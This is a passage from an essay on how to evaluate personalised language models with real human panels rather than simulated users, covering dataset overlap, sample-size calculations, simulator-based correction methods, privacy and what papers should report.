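| Comparisons | 27,172 | 18,043 | 233,319 |
| Median per person | 19 | 22 (from PRISM), 7 (from Chatbot Arena) | 67 |
| User identity | ID and detailed profile | ID, plus a profile for PRISM users | ID and demographics |
| Age | Answers from 2023, released 2024 | Released 2025, but a selection of older data | Released 2025 |

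The counts aren't fully comparable because one comparison in PRISM and Community Alignment usually involves several answers, while Ryan and colleagues split these sets into pairs.

PersonalRewardBench has a ready-made holdout, because half of its users are in the test set and no user appears in more than one part. But language models helped choose the cases. GPT-4o-mini rated the questions for how much room they left for personal taste, and Ryan and colleagues kept only the pairs on which five LLM judges disagreed strongly. Off-the-shelf LLM judges without user information are right on 52% to 57% of the remaining pairs. The benchmark is useful for comparing methods on hard cases, but a reward model's accuracy on it doesn't show how often the model would be right about ordinary questions.

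Community Alignment has far more data per person, and its answers differ more. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. When a model wrote four answers independently, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking for four answers with diverse values in a single request raised this to 60%. The researchers used such requests to write most of the opening answers in Community Alignment, because people can't choose an answer they aren't shown.

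Data from real users may still contain little individual taste, as Eldagla and colleagues' results on PRISM and Community Alignment suggest. If a personalised reward model fails on these datasets, the cause may be the data rather than the method.

Overlap between the datasets is a more immediate danger. PRISM supplied 723 of PersonalRewardBench's 854 users, so a model trained on PRISM may be tested on users from its own training data. The simulator can also introduce overlap. Ryan and colleagues' method, SynthesizeMe, writes a persona from a user's choices, using instructions that an optimiser tuned on part of PRISM and that include example personas of PRISM users. If a research group used these instructions to build its training simulator, PRISM as a whole would no longer be a clean holdout, even for a model that was never trained directly on PRISM ratings.

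The leak is probably small for a set of instructions, which can't contain much about any one person, but it could be much larger for a simulator fine-tuned on the ratings. The simulator's underlying language model may also have read the public datasets during its original training, and outsiders usually can't check. Public data are therefore best used for development, and new judgments for testing the final claim.

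### How many people

The calculations in this part are illustrations. Let *w* be the true win rate, and suppose that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting that it differs from 50%, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent judgments they need is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{4\,(w-\frac12)^2}=\frac{1.96}{(w-\frac12)^2}$$

This rule gives 196 judgments for a win rate of 60% and about 2,180 for 53%. Halving the margin over 50% quadruples the number. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses the same rule with a 90% chance of detection, which raises the constant from 1.96 to 2.63.

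Judgments from one person aren't independent. Some people will like the personalised model's style and choose it nearly every time, and others will keep rejecting it. If each person makes *m* judgments and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same person, *n* judgments are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 11 judgments per person and a correlation of 0.1, the denominator is 2, so the effective sample is half the actual one.

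| True win rate | Independent judgments | People, with 11 judgments each |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 196 | 36 |
| 55% | 784 | 143 |
| 53% | 2,180 | about 400 |
| 51% | 19,600 | about 3,560 |

Asking each person for more judgments helps only up to a point. If judgments from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, then no matter how many one person makes, they give no more information than ten independent judgments. Detecting a 53% win rate therefore takes at least 218 people. The 0.1 is an assumption that a pilot study could check. If all participants judge answers to the same few questions, judgments on the same question are also correlated, and the study needs to be larger still.

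Small panels can still detect large effects. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), 34 people compared a personalised assistant, which had learned from simulated personas, with an unpersonalised one. They preferred the personalised answer in 62% of comparisons. On the assumptions above, 25 people would be enough to detect a 62% win rate. But a panel of 34 would usually miss a win rate of 53%, and the benefit of personalisation over equally good general training may well be that small. Kirk and colleagues estimated a win rate of 51% for individual over pooled tuning. If that is the true figure, detecting it would take more than twice as many people as PRISM recruited.

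Lee suggests planning a study from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. In his example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, which implies that the full study needs about 731 judgments. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 70%, so the pilot provides very little information about how large the study should be. It is safer to decide beforehand what the smallest worthwhile improvement would be and recruit enough people to detect it.

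If a study was too small to detect a plausible improvement, researchers should call it underpowered and not conclude that the models are equally good. To show that two models are nearly equal, they need a narrow interval around 50%. Kirk and colleagues' interval of 49% to 53% comes close, since it rules out anything but a small advantage.

Selecting prompts can also make differences easier to detect by reducing the variation between prompts. Lee found about a third less of this variation in a benchmark with selected questions than in open-ended use. Researchers could choose questions on which tastes differ, but the result would then apply only to such questions.

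### Adding simulated judgments

Simulated users can reduce the number of real people needed, provided that data from real people is used to correct the simulated results. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the general method of the same name. In its examples, confidence intervals based on uncorrected model predictions missed the true value. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) adapted the method to comparing two systems.

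People judge a random sample of the test cases, and the simulator judges those cases and many more. Let *h* be the human win rate on the shared cases, *s* the simulated win rate on the same cases, and *S* the simulated win rate on the rest. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat w=h+\lambda\,(S-s)$$

where the weight λ controls how much the simulated judgments count. In an invented example, the simulator gives the personalised model a win rate of 82% overall. On the cases judged by both, the simulated win rate is 81% and the human one is 68%. The simulator overrates the model by 13 points on these cases, so with λ = 1 the corrected estimate is 82 − 13 = 69%.

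How much this helps depends on *r*, the correlation between human and simulated judgments of the same cases. With *L* shared cases and a very large number of others, the variance of the estimate is about

$$\frac{1}{L}\left(\sigma_h^2-2\lambda r\,\sigma_h\sigma_s+\lambda^2\sigma_s^2\right)$$

where σₕ and σₛ are the standard deviations of the human and simulated judgments. The best weight is λ = *r*σₕ/σₛ, and it reduces the variance by a share of *r*² compared with human judgments alone. If *r* is 0.3, the reduction is only 9%. Instead of 400 people, a study would need 364.

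The table continues the example with *r* = 0.3 and 300 shared cases, treated as independent.

| Method | Weight λ | Estimated win rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0 | 68.0% | ±5.3 points |
| Unweighted correction | 1 | 69.0% | ±5.8 points |
| Best weight | 0.36 | 68.4% | ±5.0 points |

The unweighted correction is less precise than ignoring the simulator. It removes the simulator's bias but adds its noise, which is worth accepting in this example only if the correlation is above 0.42.

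Existing simulators would modestly reduce the number of human judgments needed. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, the correlations between people and the five LLM judges would reduce the variance by 1% to 14%. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.48, which would reduce it by 23%. However, that correlation is for how strongly an answer expresses a given value, while the reduction depends on the correlation for how much better one answer is than the other. A simulator would need a correlation of about 0.71 to halve the number of human judgments.

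A simulator that tends to prefer what people dislike can also save human judgments, because the weight λ is then negative. Researchers have to estimate the best λ from the shared cases, which is unreliable when there are few of them. Gao, Sicilia and Shi offer an alternative significance test for small samples, but it relies on stronger assumptions about symmetry.

People's time is better used judging the cases where the simulator is least certain. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) gives each case a known probability of going to a person, based partly on the language model's stated confidence. Among the cases people judge, those that had a low probability count for more in the estimate, which keeps it unbiased even if the model's confidence is misplaced. Researchers who pick the cases that look interesting can't make this correction, because they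 don't know the probabilities.

### When the shared cases aren't a random sample

The correction assumes that the simulator's average error is the same on the shared cases as on the rest. This holds, apart from chance differences, if the shared cases are a random sample, but it may not hold if they come from volunteers who skip some of the questions.

Suppose that a quarter of the test cases are about emotional wellbeing and that nobody agrees to judge them. The simulator overrates the personalised model by 33 points on these cases and by 13 points on the rest. Its average error is then 18 points, so the true win rate is 82 − 18 = 64%. The correction gives 82 − 13 = 69% because it uses only the judged cases, and its margin of error does not reflect the bias from leaving out the others.

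Real studies lose participants. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) notes that 104 of PRISM's 1,500 participants completed the background survey but gave no ratings. The organisers of DICES, a dataset on conversational safety, excluded 19 of 123 raters for failing attention checks.

Guerdan and colleagues propose a correction for such gaps that uses two models. One predicts human ratings from the rater's characteristics, the content and a simulated user's rating. The other estimates how much weight each human rating should have, with more for the kinds of people and content that are missing from the sample. Their estimate is

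$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat\mu_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat\alpha_j\,(Y_j-\hat\mu_j)$$

The first term averages the predictions μ̂ over the *N* cases that researchers want to know about. The second term corrects this average using the differences between the human ratings *Y* and the predictions in the sample of *n* cases, weighted by α̂, which is zero where a rating is missing. The method is called doubly robust because it works if either the predictions or the weights are good enough.

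Tests of the method used artificially biased samples. On DICES, which has real ratings of harmfulness, the method's 95% intervals contained the true average 86% of the time, compared with 40% and 1% for two versions of prediction-powered inference. On data based on PRISM, the figures were 93%, 66% and 0%, but GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings. The method fell short of 95% on both datasets, so it corrects for much, but not all, of the bias in a sample.

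Weighting can't correct for kinds of cases that nobody judged. The method also assumes that people who match on everything recorded would give the same ratings, on average, whether or not they took part. If volunteers like chatbots more than other people of the same age, gender and country do, the estimate will be too high.

Both kinds of correction also require a simulator that hasn't learned from the shared judgments. If it has, its error on the shared cases will be unusually small, and the correction will be too small for the rest. The formulas treat cases as independent, but judgments from the same person may not be, so the margins of error should come from resampling whole people rather than single judgments.

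### Objections to testing with people

The usual objection to a real-user holdout is its cost, which depends on how small an effect researchers want to detect. At the £10.40 per session that Kirk and colleagues paid, 400 people would cost about £4,200 before fees, which many research groups can afford. The 3,560 people needed to detect a 51% win rate would cost about £37,000. A group that can't afford that can still make a weaker claim, such as that any benefit is probably below three points. Small qualitative studies are also useful, as Balepur and colleagues' 21 interviews revealed problems that a win rate would have hidden.

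Privacy is harder to deal with, because a test of personalisation needs personal information. Researchers can let participants skip questions, store answers under pseudonyms and delete data on request. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study of relationship advice, let participants leave survey questions blank and ask for their data to be permanently deleted after learning what the study was about. An ethics board also reviewed the study.

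The wrong-person control adds a privacy risk because it shows one participant an answer written for another. A phrase like "Since you're recovering from surgery" could reveal a real person's medical history to a stranger. Researchers need consent for this, and they should remove identifying details from a profile before using it to write an answer for someone else. To keep the comparison fair, they would also have to remove the same kinds of detail from the participant's own profile.

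Paid panels also differ from the general public. PRISM has census-matched samples only for the UK and the US, and its participants all speak English. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset from several countries, criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries and having little diversity of values. Community Alignment covers five countries, and two-thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English, but its participants are paid annotators too. These limits don't make simulated users a better choice, since their personas often come from similar surveys. A company can recruit from its own users, and academic researchers can limit their claims to the population they sampled.

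The most serious objection is that people may prefer answers that aren't good for them. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, for example, favoured the more sycophantic conversations. The evidence is mixed, though. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in English comparisons from Community Alignment, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the alternative 16.5% of the time and less agreeable 15.7% of the time. Even so, we can't tell from a choice made after two minutes whether the advice was good.

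Longer studies can partly answer this objection. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk to a model about relationships on five consecutive days. One group's model remembered earlier sessions, another's had a summary of a survey about the user, and a third group's had no personal information. How competent and useful people found the model, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use, not with personalisation. Without the third group, the researchers might have credited personalisation with changes that happened anyway. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice, which a win rate wouldn't have shown.

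Five days is still short, and relationship advice is only one use of a chatbot. Going by its pay rates and average session length, the study paid participants about $56 each, or $56,000 in all, so few groups could run such a study for every new model. A cheaper option is to contact participants again after a week or two and ask whether they followed the advice and whether it helped. If there is an objective outcome, such as a test score after tutoring, researchers should measure that too.

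### What a paper should report

Readers can judge a claim about personalisation much better if the paper includes:

- how many people the researchers invited, how many started and finished, and how they compare with the intended users
- what information about each participant the model received, and how long before the test the researchers collected it
- win rates against an equally trained unpersonalised model and against answers written for somebody else, with the average length of each model's answers
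- confidence intervals that allow for repeated judgments by the same person, and the smallest win rate that the study could reliably detect
- participants' self-consistency on repeated pairs
- the simulated win rate on exactly the pairs that people judged, and the correlation between the two sets of judgments
- every human dataset that went into the simulator, including any used to write or tune its prompts
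- how many versions of the model the researchers tried on these participants, and how they decided when to stop collecting data
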